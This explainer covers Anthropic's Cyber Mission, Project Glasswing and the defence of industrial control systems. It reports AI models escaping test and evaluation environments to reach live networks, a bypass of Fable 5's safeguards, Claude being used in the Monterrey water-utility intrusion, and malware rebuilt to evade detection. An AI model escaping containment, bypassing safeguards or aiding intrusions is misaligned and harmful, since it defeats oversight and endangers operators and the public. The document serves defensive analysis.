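# Anthropic's Cyber Mission and its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program

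## What Anthropic announced on October 8, 2026

Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission on October 8, 2026. The mission offers help to people who defend computer systems against attack, starting with those who protect public utilities and those who maintain the open-source software used in other software. It launched with the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (CIDP), which supplies AI models, engineers and threat research to companies that protect industrial systems, and OSS Scanner, which checks open-source software for security flaws at no charge.

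The launch post, *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026), called the Mission "a long-term commitment to securing the systems everyone depends on". The news site Axios had the story first, publishing *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) the same day. Some accounts date the launch to October 9, probably because much of the coverage came out then. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026), published on October 9, dates the announcement to Thursday, October 8.

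### The two starting areas

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as water utilities. The organization that runs such a system is its operator. Anthropic is starting with government systems and the operational technology (OT) behind power grids, water systems and transportation networks. OT consists of the controllers, control software and industrial networks that run physical equipment. At a waterworks, it includes the device that switches on a pump when the tank runs low, but not the office computer that prints the bills.

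For the Mission, the problem with OT is that it is hard to repair. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or equipment that an attacker could use, such as a home security camera that lets in anyone who knows the factory password. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. A phone can restart overnight to install one, but Constantin notes that operators often cannot take industrial systems offline in the same way, so known vulnerabilities can remain unpatched for years.

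The CIDP reaches these systems through companies that operators already rely on, 11 of them at launch. Government systems are part of the same starting area, but Anthropic had begun that work earlier, with a June 2026 program for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to Constantin, Anthropic reported having given Claude models and technical support to more than half of US states. Johnson (2026), in the CyberScoop trade article *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, instead reports that Anthropic offered this help, both to the states and to large infrastructure operators. The help covers scanning and patching code, responding to break-ins, and red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points. An offer doesn't show that state agencies are using the tools, and neither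 account gives the number that are.

The other starting area is open-source software, which is code that anyone may read, use and change. One example is OpenSSL, which many websites use to encrypt their connection with a visitor's browser. A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which changes go in. Many products contain the same open-source components, so a single flaw can expose all of them. A patch to the shared component can help all of these products once their makers install it.

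Anthropic described its open-source work as finding vulnerabilities, proposing patches and "hardening the underlying code", which means making the code more resistant to attack in general. OSS Scanner finds the vulnerabilities and proposes the patches. Enrolled projects get reports directly from the model, without human review, according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page. There is less concrete work to cite for the hardening. Johnson reports a long-term goal of developing new security architectures and coding standards, and of automating most patching and most triage (checking whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is).

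Anthropic also promised to expand the Mission into new areas, but the promise included no date and no specific areas. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *Security* page, which indexes the company's security news, listed no later Mission announcement. This is weak evidence of inactivity because the index is incomplete and omits an expansion of another cybersecurity program that Anthropic announced on October 6.

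### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's case for the Mission starts with its own products. In the launch post, Anthropic acknowledged that frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, can help attackers exploit vulnerabilities and carry out operations against computer systems. The company cannot simply remove this ability. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the October 6 announcement, explains that a security team needs the same skill to find and fix a flaw that an intruder needs to exploit it. Anthropic therefore blocks most cybersecurity work in the models it sells to the general public and lets vetted professionals apply for access with fewer blocks. Unvetted defenders run into the same refusals as criminals, so Anthropic has to bring its models to defenders deliberately if they are to benefit.

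There is evidence that attackers use AI. The Anthropic index lists a September 2026 report on operations from the previous eight months in which people tried to use Claude for malicious purposes. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds further cases. In fall 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. In a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into a third party's live network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy and a founding partner of the CIDP, so it has a commercial interest in the threat looking large.

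Anthropic framed the danger in the launch post as misuse, but operators also have to worry about AI agents that act without a hostile person directing them. According to Booz Allen, the model in the July incident acted independently. The Anthropic index lists three incidents, made public the same month, in which a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed real systems.

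Anthropic also said that state-sponsored groups have worked for years to establish footholds in the systems of many sectors, with the aim of disrupting them. A foothold is a lasting presence in someone else's network, which an attacker can keep without yet doing any damage. Anthropic did not name a group or an incident alongside this claim. If the claim is right, defenders need to do more than find and patch flaws, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. They also have to look for intruders, and knowing how particular groups behave helps them do so. That is a reason for the CIDP to include threat research as well as models.

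The people who would do this work are short of money and staff. Anthropic credited infrastructure defenders and the open-source community with decades of security experience, but said that they severely lack resources and that AI has made the shortage worse. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* points out that volunteers or nonprofit foundations often run even very widely used open-source projects, and may lack the people to defend them fully. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Cyber Mission* (2026), a Brazilian news report on the launch, Anthropic also said that advanced AI tools have not yet reached enough of the defenders who need them.

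The last reason concerns Anthropic's own earlier work, Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and gave vetted organizations the company's strongest models for defensive use. Its partners found many vulnerabilities, but Anthropic acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Antipov's Russian report on the launch, *Anthropic запускает защиту электростанций и бесплатную проверку критического открытого кода* (2026), summarizes the explanation: finding an error is easier than verifying it, agreeing on a fix and installing the update safely. Figures in Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) show that work piles up at the verification stage. In six months of scanning important open-source projects, Anthropic's models produced more than 29,000 candidate findings, meaning possible vulnerabilities that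 no person had yet checked. People reviewed about 6,000 of them.

It is unclear whether more scanning helps with that. OSS Scanner avoids the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic by having maintainers check the findings, but Anthropic itself says maintainers are short of resources. Still, Johnson reports that some organizations had asked for everything the model found in their software, including unreviewed findings. Anthropic has also restricted the service to teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and have time for more, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Other projects can stay with the slower reports that people have reviewed. So the free scans will mostly reach projects with some spare capacity. A project whose only volunteer is already behind needs another person to help, or the automated triage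 and patching that Anthropic describes as a long-term goal.

Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Johnson quotes, that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". It believes, though, that frontier models can help find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them to cut off power or make water unsafe. Its first step is to work with a small group of providers to learn which methods are effective and practical. The CIDP therefore seems closer to a trial than to a finished remedy, and it is unlikely to have reached most utilities in its first months.

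### Commitments and intentions

Anthropic used the word "commitment" for the Mission as a whole, but outsiders can test only some of its promises. For example, they can check whether a service promised for free is actually free, but they cannot say that a planned expansion is late if Anthropic gave no date for it. The table sorts the main statements by whether outsiders can test them and notes what Anthropic left open in each.

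| Statement | Kind | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner scans enrolled projects periodically and free of charge | Checkable commitment | How often it scans; which applicants get in |
| The CIDP provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that protect OT | Checkable commitment | How many engineers; who pays for computing |
| More than 90% of OSS Scanner's findings will be real | Forecast that maintainers can test | The date by which it should hold |
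| AI will favor defense in two years | Forecast with a date | How anyone would measure it |
| The Mission is long-term | Intention | How long |
| The Mission will expand to new areas | Intention | Which areas, and when |
| Automation will take over most triage and patching | Intention | When; how much counts as "most" |

Even the firmest entries leave Anthropic some discretion. Anthropic promises "periodic" scans through OSS Scanner, but Pogorelec reports that their frequency depends on demand and on how widely people use a project. A maintainer who waits months for a second scan therefore could not show that Anthropic had broken its promise. Anthropic also decides admission case by case, favoring established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security. Brand-new projects do not typically qualify.

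The existence of the CIDP is easy to confirm because its partners are outside companies that can confirm it themselves. The Japanese industrial group Hitachi, for example, has said it will join the program's working groups and share its OT expertise, Constantin reports. The size of Anthropic's contribution is much harder to establish. According to Sabin, Anthropic did not specify whether partners get the models free or who covers the cost of running them. The program could therefore be partly a sales channel for Claude, if partners pay the ordinary price, or a subsidy, if Anthropic pays.

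Jornal 24 Horas reports the passages containing both forecasts. Antipov rightly notes that the 90% figure is an expectation and not yet a demonstrated accuracy. It is still the more useful forecast, because each maintainer who checks a batch of reports tests it on a small scale. There is no agreed way to measure whether AI favors defense in two years, roughly October 2028, and both sides could point to successes by then.

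Neither Anthropic's outline of the Mission nor the reports by Sabin, Johnson and Constantin give a budget, deadline or numerical target for the Mission as a whole. Anthropic was more specific about Project Glasswing, for which it committed up to $100 million in usage credits (prepaid use of Claude rather than cash) and gave $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organizations. It later set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers secure their software. Without a comparable figure for the Cyber Mission, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is larger than the earlier programs or how much of its spending is new.

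Anthropic could also have promised to raise the share of reported vulnerabilities that are patched to a given level by a given date, because it already tracks both numbers. By November 2, 2026, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, according to its public disclosure dashboard. Anthropic has not defined the "sufficient" reduction in risk that Glasswing failed to reach, so it has not stated what would count as success for the Cyber Mission.

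## Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity programs, April to August 2026

In the six months before the Cyber Mission, Anthropic made several changes to who could use its strongest models for security work and how they could use them. In April it gave about 50 organizations access to a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. By August it was offering the findings of that model's successor to business customers who could not use the successor directly, and it had promised to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

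### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of a machine. Developers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

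Mythos Preview was especially far ahead of earlier models in exploitation, which means turning a flaw into a working attack. The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie note in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that it built 181 usable attacks from flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, while Anthropic's previous flagship model built two.

Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, including some that would be less careful about who used their models. It wanted defenders to find and patch serious flaws before that happened. A wider release of models this strong would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output.

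Eleven outside organizations joined as launch partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave model access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could all use the model directly on their own code and on open-source code.

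Anthropic meant the promised usage credits, up to $100 million, to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). Of the $4 million in donations, Anthropic gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners agreed to tell each other what they learned, as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

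### The dispute over restricted access

Schneier and Lie said that holding the model back was evidence of Anthropic's seriousness, but they objected that a private company was deciding alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that people with no say would suffer from its mistakes. They also argued that 50 companies could not replace the expertise of the whole research community. Mythos Preview was probably weakest on specialized software, such as industrial control systems and medical devices, because it had seen less of it in training. An attacker who knew that equipment well could supply the missing knowledge. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of performance figures and funded access for academic researchers.

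The Linux Foundation was one of the launch partners. Its *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented the project as a way to give maintainers the advanced security tools that organizations with large budgets already had. It warned against leaving the best tools with the few who have "the cash and the headcount".

Other critics doubted that anyone should depend on Anthropic's choices. While India's government was seeking access, Prakash (2026) argued in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* that relying on a proprietary model for national security is an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get the model. Axios also pointed out that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they would not sell openly.

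Anthropic's case for restriction depends on Mythos Preview being much more capable than the models attackers could already get. Schneier and Lie questioned this, noting that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. In a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic granted that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but maintained that they miss the most sophisticated ones and exploit flaws less effectively. Outside tests support at least the claim about exploitation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks.

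Restricting access also works only if it keeps unauthorized people out. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

Unlike these critics, the White House wanted to limit access, and in late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organizations to the first 50. According to The Next Web, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was among the users. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported, and said talks about adding organizations were continuing.

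### First results and the June expansion

The May 22 update came about halfway through the promised 90 days. Most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

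Anthropic had meanwhile used Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but confirmed a high or critical severity for only 1,094 (62.4%).

These figures partly answer Schneier and Lie's complaint in April that Anthropic had published how often contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model raised false alarms. In the May sample, a little under one report in ten was a false alarm. Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 1,752 reports for checking, so the rate for everything the model reports could be higher. It also published no comparable check of the partners' 10,000 findings, only Cloudflare's judgment that the model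 raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Outsiders therefore cannot verify the 10,000 count, which Anthropic compiled.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had an ordinary reason to withhold them, since people who find a flaw conventionally wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. But the delay meant that nobody could properly check the program's main result while Anthropic was deciding how to expand it.

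By May, Anthropic had concluded that verifying and patching flaws was now the slow part. Some open-source maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests patches, had helped fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, using a weaker public model. Anthropic said companies were faster largely because they can assign their own staff, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for a volunteer.

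On June 2, Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were vendors whose code other organizations rely on. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet security requirements before getting access.

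Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how well it had chosen them. But SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Other members announced their own participation, including Oxide, which designs computer hardware and the software that runs on it. Oxide joined later to look for flaws in its own code, from the firmware to the network software.

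Anthropic also said in the June announcement that it would "steadily shift" its support from finding vulnerabilities to reporting them, fixing them and getting the patched software installed. Patching had been part of Glasswing from the start, and many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches and check new code before release. Anthropic also thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need tools this strong. It could not vet that many one at a time, so it needed a version of the model that was safe to sell to anyone.

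### The June suspension

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products built on the same new model. Fable 5 was released to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards, went to Glasswing members and replaced Mythos Preview at less than half the price. Fable 5 relied on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead of Fable 5.

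Anthropic released Fable 5 soon after writing, on June 2, that no developer it knew of, itself included, had safeguards robust enough for a general release. The change may be partly because Anthropic settled for strong but imprecise safeguards, which it admitted would make Fable 5 refuse some harmless requests. Testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks, and had found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short trial.

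On the evening of June 12, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model (Kahn, 2026). The order used export controls, which normally govern sales of sensitive technology abroad, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Glasswing members lost Mythos 5 three days after they first got access to it.

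The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that a narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent legal process.

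In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim was specific, and Amazon and the government had the same report and could dispute it.

Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a first set of US organizations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), but that day Anthropic was still negotiating with it over Mythos 5 access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the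 foreign ones. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

As concessions, Anthropic added a classifier and promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licensing rules, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

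The episode gave Prakash's warning more force than it had in April. A hospital or utility outside the United States could meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still lose access to the model overnight because of a US government decision. Schneier and Lie had objected to one company making such choices alone. By July the government also had a large part in them, but the public still had no process for questioning them.

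### Results without the model

On August 21, Anthropic described a way to help more defenders without giving them direct access to Mythos 5. It reasoned that direct access is the greatest danger because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model toward harmful work. A user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model.

Claude Security was the first product to work this way. A customer on one of Anthropic's Enterprise plans picks a codebase, and Mythos 5 scans it in the background. The customer gets a list of findings, each with the type of flaw, severity and confidence ratings, and a proposed fix. The customer then uses whichever Claude models it already has to write the patch, which a person must approve before it goes in. Customers pay the usual token rate for scans. Some risk remains because a detailed description of an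 unpatched flaw would also help an attacker. Anthropic presents the service as a way for customers to scan code they own.

Anthropic also planned to put Mythos 5 inside the security products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. A utility could then benefit from the model without applying to Anthropic or learning a new tool. The CIDP later reached operators indirectly in the same way. In August, only the scanning was available, and the partner products were still planned.

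The Defender Advantage Fund, announced the same day, offered $35 million in usage credits to organizations that secure open-source software by patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, or redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to begin with a few large pilot grants. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) identified the fund's weakness: "Credits are not maintainers." A shortage of maintainers had held up many of Glasswing's fixes.

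Anthropic created the Cyber Verification Program for security work that requires direct access to a model. ITPro reported that it began in April with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, a public model whose cyber abilities Anthropic had tried to reduce during training. The program was free and initially covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, which are weaker than the Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval allowed vetted professionals to do work that serves both attack and defense, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Requests with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, remained prohibited for everyone.

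In August, Anthropic promised to add Mythos-class models to the program, and on October 6 it added them with three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Glasswing's members move to the highest, Specialized Access, for which Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new organization. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists other grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could legally force an applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic takes particular care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Critics who wanted published criteria now have some, although Anthropic and the government still make the decision.

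The October rules also let approved companies apply to sell managed services, in which their own staff use the model on a customer's systems and deliver a report or repaired code. These services suit customers that have no one to run the model, for whom usage credits alone are not enough. Anthropic's June program for state and local governments had already combined models with technical support, and two days after the new rules, the CIDP added engineers who work on site.

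## Why industrial control systems are hard to defend, and what AI changes

The software companies in Project Glasswing could fix their own code and ship an update. A water or power utility usually cannot do that for its plant equipment, because another company made the equipment and the plant has to keep running. Some of the weaknesses that expose plants to intruders are also not coding mistakes, so they cannot be patched. A model that finds flaws quickly therefore helps a utility less than it helps a software company.

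### How an industrial network is layered

Engineers usually draw an industrial network as a stack, with the machines at the bottom and the office computers at the top. At a waterworks, the bottom layer holds pumps, valves and tank-level sensors. Above them are the controllers, small rugged computers that each run a short program in a loop, such as one that switches on a pump when a tank runs low.

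In the next layer up, the people who run the plant use screens that show levels, flows and alarms and let them change a set value or switch on a pump by hand. Software called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers readings from many sites and sends commands back. The top layer is the office network, which handles email and billing and connects to the internet.

A server called a gateway often sits between the office and the plant, passing data up from the control systems so that managers can see how much water the plant has produced. Some gateways also pass commands down. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, a founding partner of the CIDP, describes a gateway at a Mexican water utility that offered both monitoring and control through a web page inside the office network. Firewalls help keep the layers apart by blocking connections that the operator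 has not allowed.

Because of these layers, an intruder who gets into an employee's email cannot immediately control a pump. The intruder first has to find the gateway, get past it and learn enough about the plant to affect its equipment. Defenders rely on intruders needing time and knowledge to do this.

Many older plants had the simpler protection of not being connected to the outside. SimSpace's *Critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, a vendor's article, points out that designers built these systems for isolation that no longer exists. Operators have since added connections for remote maintenance and data collection. *ICS-SimLab* (2025), a paper on simulating industrial plants, says the move toward internet-facing services has increased the risk of attack.

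### Why patches arrive slowly

Operators expect a controller to last about as long as the machinery it runs, which can be decades. According to SimSpace, the controller in a water plant may be older than some of the employees, and the screens in a power substation may run on an operating system that Microsoft stopped supporting years ago. Manufacturers normally stop writing patches once support ends, so when another flaw is found, the operator has to replace the equipment or block attackers from reaching it.

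Even when a patch exists, operators often wait to install it until a planned shutdown, which may be months away, because a water system runs continuously. A failed update is also more serious than it would be in an office, because if a controller doesn't start, part of a town may lose water pressure. An operator can reasonably decide that a patch is riskier than the flaw it fixes, especially if an intruder could exploit the flaw only from inside the plant's network.

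Operators often need the vendor's approval too. The vendor tests each patch with its control system, including patches for the Windows computers that the system runs on. An operator who installs a patch without approval may lose the vendor's support. A flaw in an open-source component inside a controller can take especially long to fix, because the maintainer has to repair the component, the vendor has to build the repair into new controller software, and the operator has to wait for a shutdown to install it. OSS Scanner can speed up only the first of these steps.

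Careful operators also want to test a change before they rely on it. *ICS-SimLab* describes using a working control system for security research as unrealistic and sometimes hazardous, so a test needs spare equipment or a simulation. A large vendor can afford these but a utility that serves a few thousand people rarely can, which is a practical reason for the CIDP to work through suppliers. Such a utility may have no security specialist, and the person who looks after its computers may have several other jobs. That person has to learn which new flaws affect the plant, ask the vendor about each one and arrange the shutdown. A longer list of flaws makes this work harder unless someone helps to sort it.

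### Weaknesses that no patch removes

In many industrial systems the software behaves exactly as its maker intended, and the trouble is that the wrong person can use it.

Default passwords are the simplest example. The manufacturer sets the password and often prints it in the manual, and a device that accepts it is working as designed. Someone at the plant has to change it on every device and give the new one to the staff and contractors who need it.

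Missing authentication is harder to fix. Authentication verifies that a person or machine is who it claims to be. Many of the protocols that controllers use to exchange messages were designed when plants were isolated, and they have no such check. With the original form of Modbus, a common protocol from 1979, a controller cannot verify whether a command came from the operator's screen or an intruder's laptop. Adding authentication means changing the equipment at both ends of the connection, and old controllers may not be able to run the newer version of the protocol.

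Exposed connections are often left over from earlier work. A technician who wanted to reach a pumping station from home may have connected it directly to the internet, or a contractor may have installed a modem and forgotten about it. Such a connection is easy to remove once someone knows about it, but plants that have grown over decades often have no complete list of their equipment.

Dragos found that AI-assisted intrusions relied on misused passwords and network paths from the office to the plant, and used no new industrial techniques. A tool that reads source code would miss most of these weaknesses. The CIDP's on-site engineers may therefore matter more to a utility than the scanning, because they can see what equipment is connected and how it is set up. A model could help them, for instance by comparing the plant's settings with the manuals, but only after someone has collected those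 settings.

### The intrusion in Monterrey

In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico, and used Claude to explore the network. The break-in was part of a campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 against several Mexican government organizations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos to help with those related to the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly attack scripts written by AI.

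Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The intruder asked Claude for a broad survey of the office network and gave it no background on industrial systems. During the survey, Claude found the gateway, identified it as a route toward the plant's controls and rated it a valuable target. It then made a large automated attempt to guess the password, which failed. Dragos saw no further evidence that the intruder had breached the industrial network.

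So an ordinary password that Claude could not guess kept the intruder out at that point. If a factory password had still been in place, the intruder might have reached a web page that could control equipment. The case supports the usual advice about basic precautions.

In Dragos' view, AI mainly saved the intruder time and effort. The techniques were already public, but Claude combined them into a 17,000-line program and kept revising it as parts failed. A separate tool for controlling hacked machines went from basic to professional quality within two days. Claude also identified the gateway within hours of the intruder entering the office network, which would normally take a person considerably longer.

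That identification is the most worrying part for utilities. Layers protect a plant partly because many criminals who get into an office network don't recognize a gateway or have no interest in one. The Monterrey intruder had shown no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and no earlier intention to attack them, but Claude supplied the knowledge and pointed out the target.

Dragos said it had seen no real investigation in which attackers used autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that the models gave attackers no new abilities specific to industrial systems. A company that sells industrial security has little reason to play down the threat, so this assessment deserves some weight, although it describes the models of early 2026. Dragos also recommends adding monitoring because preventive measures will sometimes fail. This advice serves its business interests, but it is sensible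 for a plant that cannot patch its equipment quickly.

### AI in other attacks

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. None of its hacking cases describes an intruder reaching a plant's controls. In the closest case, which involved an energy company, criminals claimed they could remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

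The report still matters to utilities because an office network can be the way into a plant, as it nearly was in Monterrey. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched equipment at the edge of the network and deceptive emails, all of which defenders had seen before. AI reduced the work these methods required. Some breaches took two to three hours, and individual operators handled dozens of victims at once. Anthropic argues that this reduction makes it worthwhile to attack targets that were once marginal. A small utility could easily be one of these. Anthropic also thinks that obscurity no longer protects unusual systems, because attackers can use a model to quickly make sense of a configuration few people know.

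Two of the cases affect defenses that utilities rely on. Chinese-speaking operators used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products and network appliances, the kind of equipment that can separate an office network from a plant network. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Tools that recognize only known malware are less useful against such a group. Monitoring the plant's network for strange commands should work better, since an intruder who wants to move a valve still has to send a command.

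Anthropic selected its most notable cases and could see only what people did with its own models, so the report cannot show how common such attacks are. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with the Fable or Mythos models, so these attackers achieved their results with weaker ones.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. By November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that helps organizations deal with attacks, had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency, whose view does not depend on one company's models, noted that none of the weaknesses was new. It attributed the attackers' lower costs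 largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers of access. A developer that blocks dangerous requests to its own model cannot block them on someone else's open model.

These figures cover all kinds of organizations, but NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns specifically of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in the UK within two years.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

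The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, or cyber ranges, including an industrial control system called Cooling Tower. Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking OT. A newer version of Mythos later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, The Decoder reported. The ranges in those tests began after the attacker had gained access to the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so completing one does not show that a model can gain that access.

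On December 1, AISI published results for a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a simulation of a company's office network, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

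Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

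Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulated network had no security team. The runs therefore show that the model could find a way through, but not that it could do so unnoticed. Staff who spot an intruder can lock an account or disconnect a machine, and 15 hours would often be enough time to do so. A model that had to stay hidden might also need to work more slowly. The perfect score probably overstates the danger to a bank whose staff monitor its network day and night. It is a better guide to the danger for a small utility where nobody checks the logs over the weekend, and which may be less well protected than Zero Energy was.

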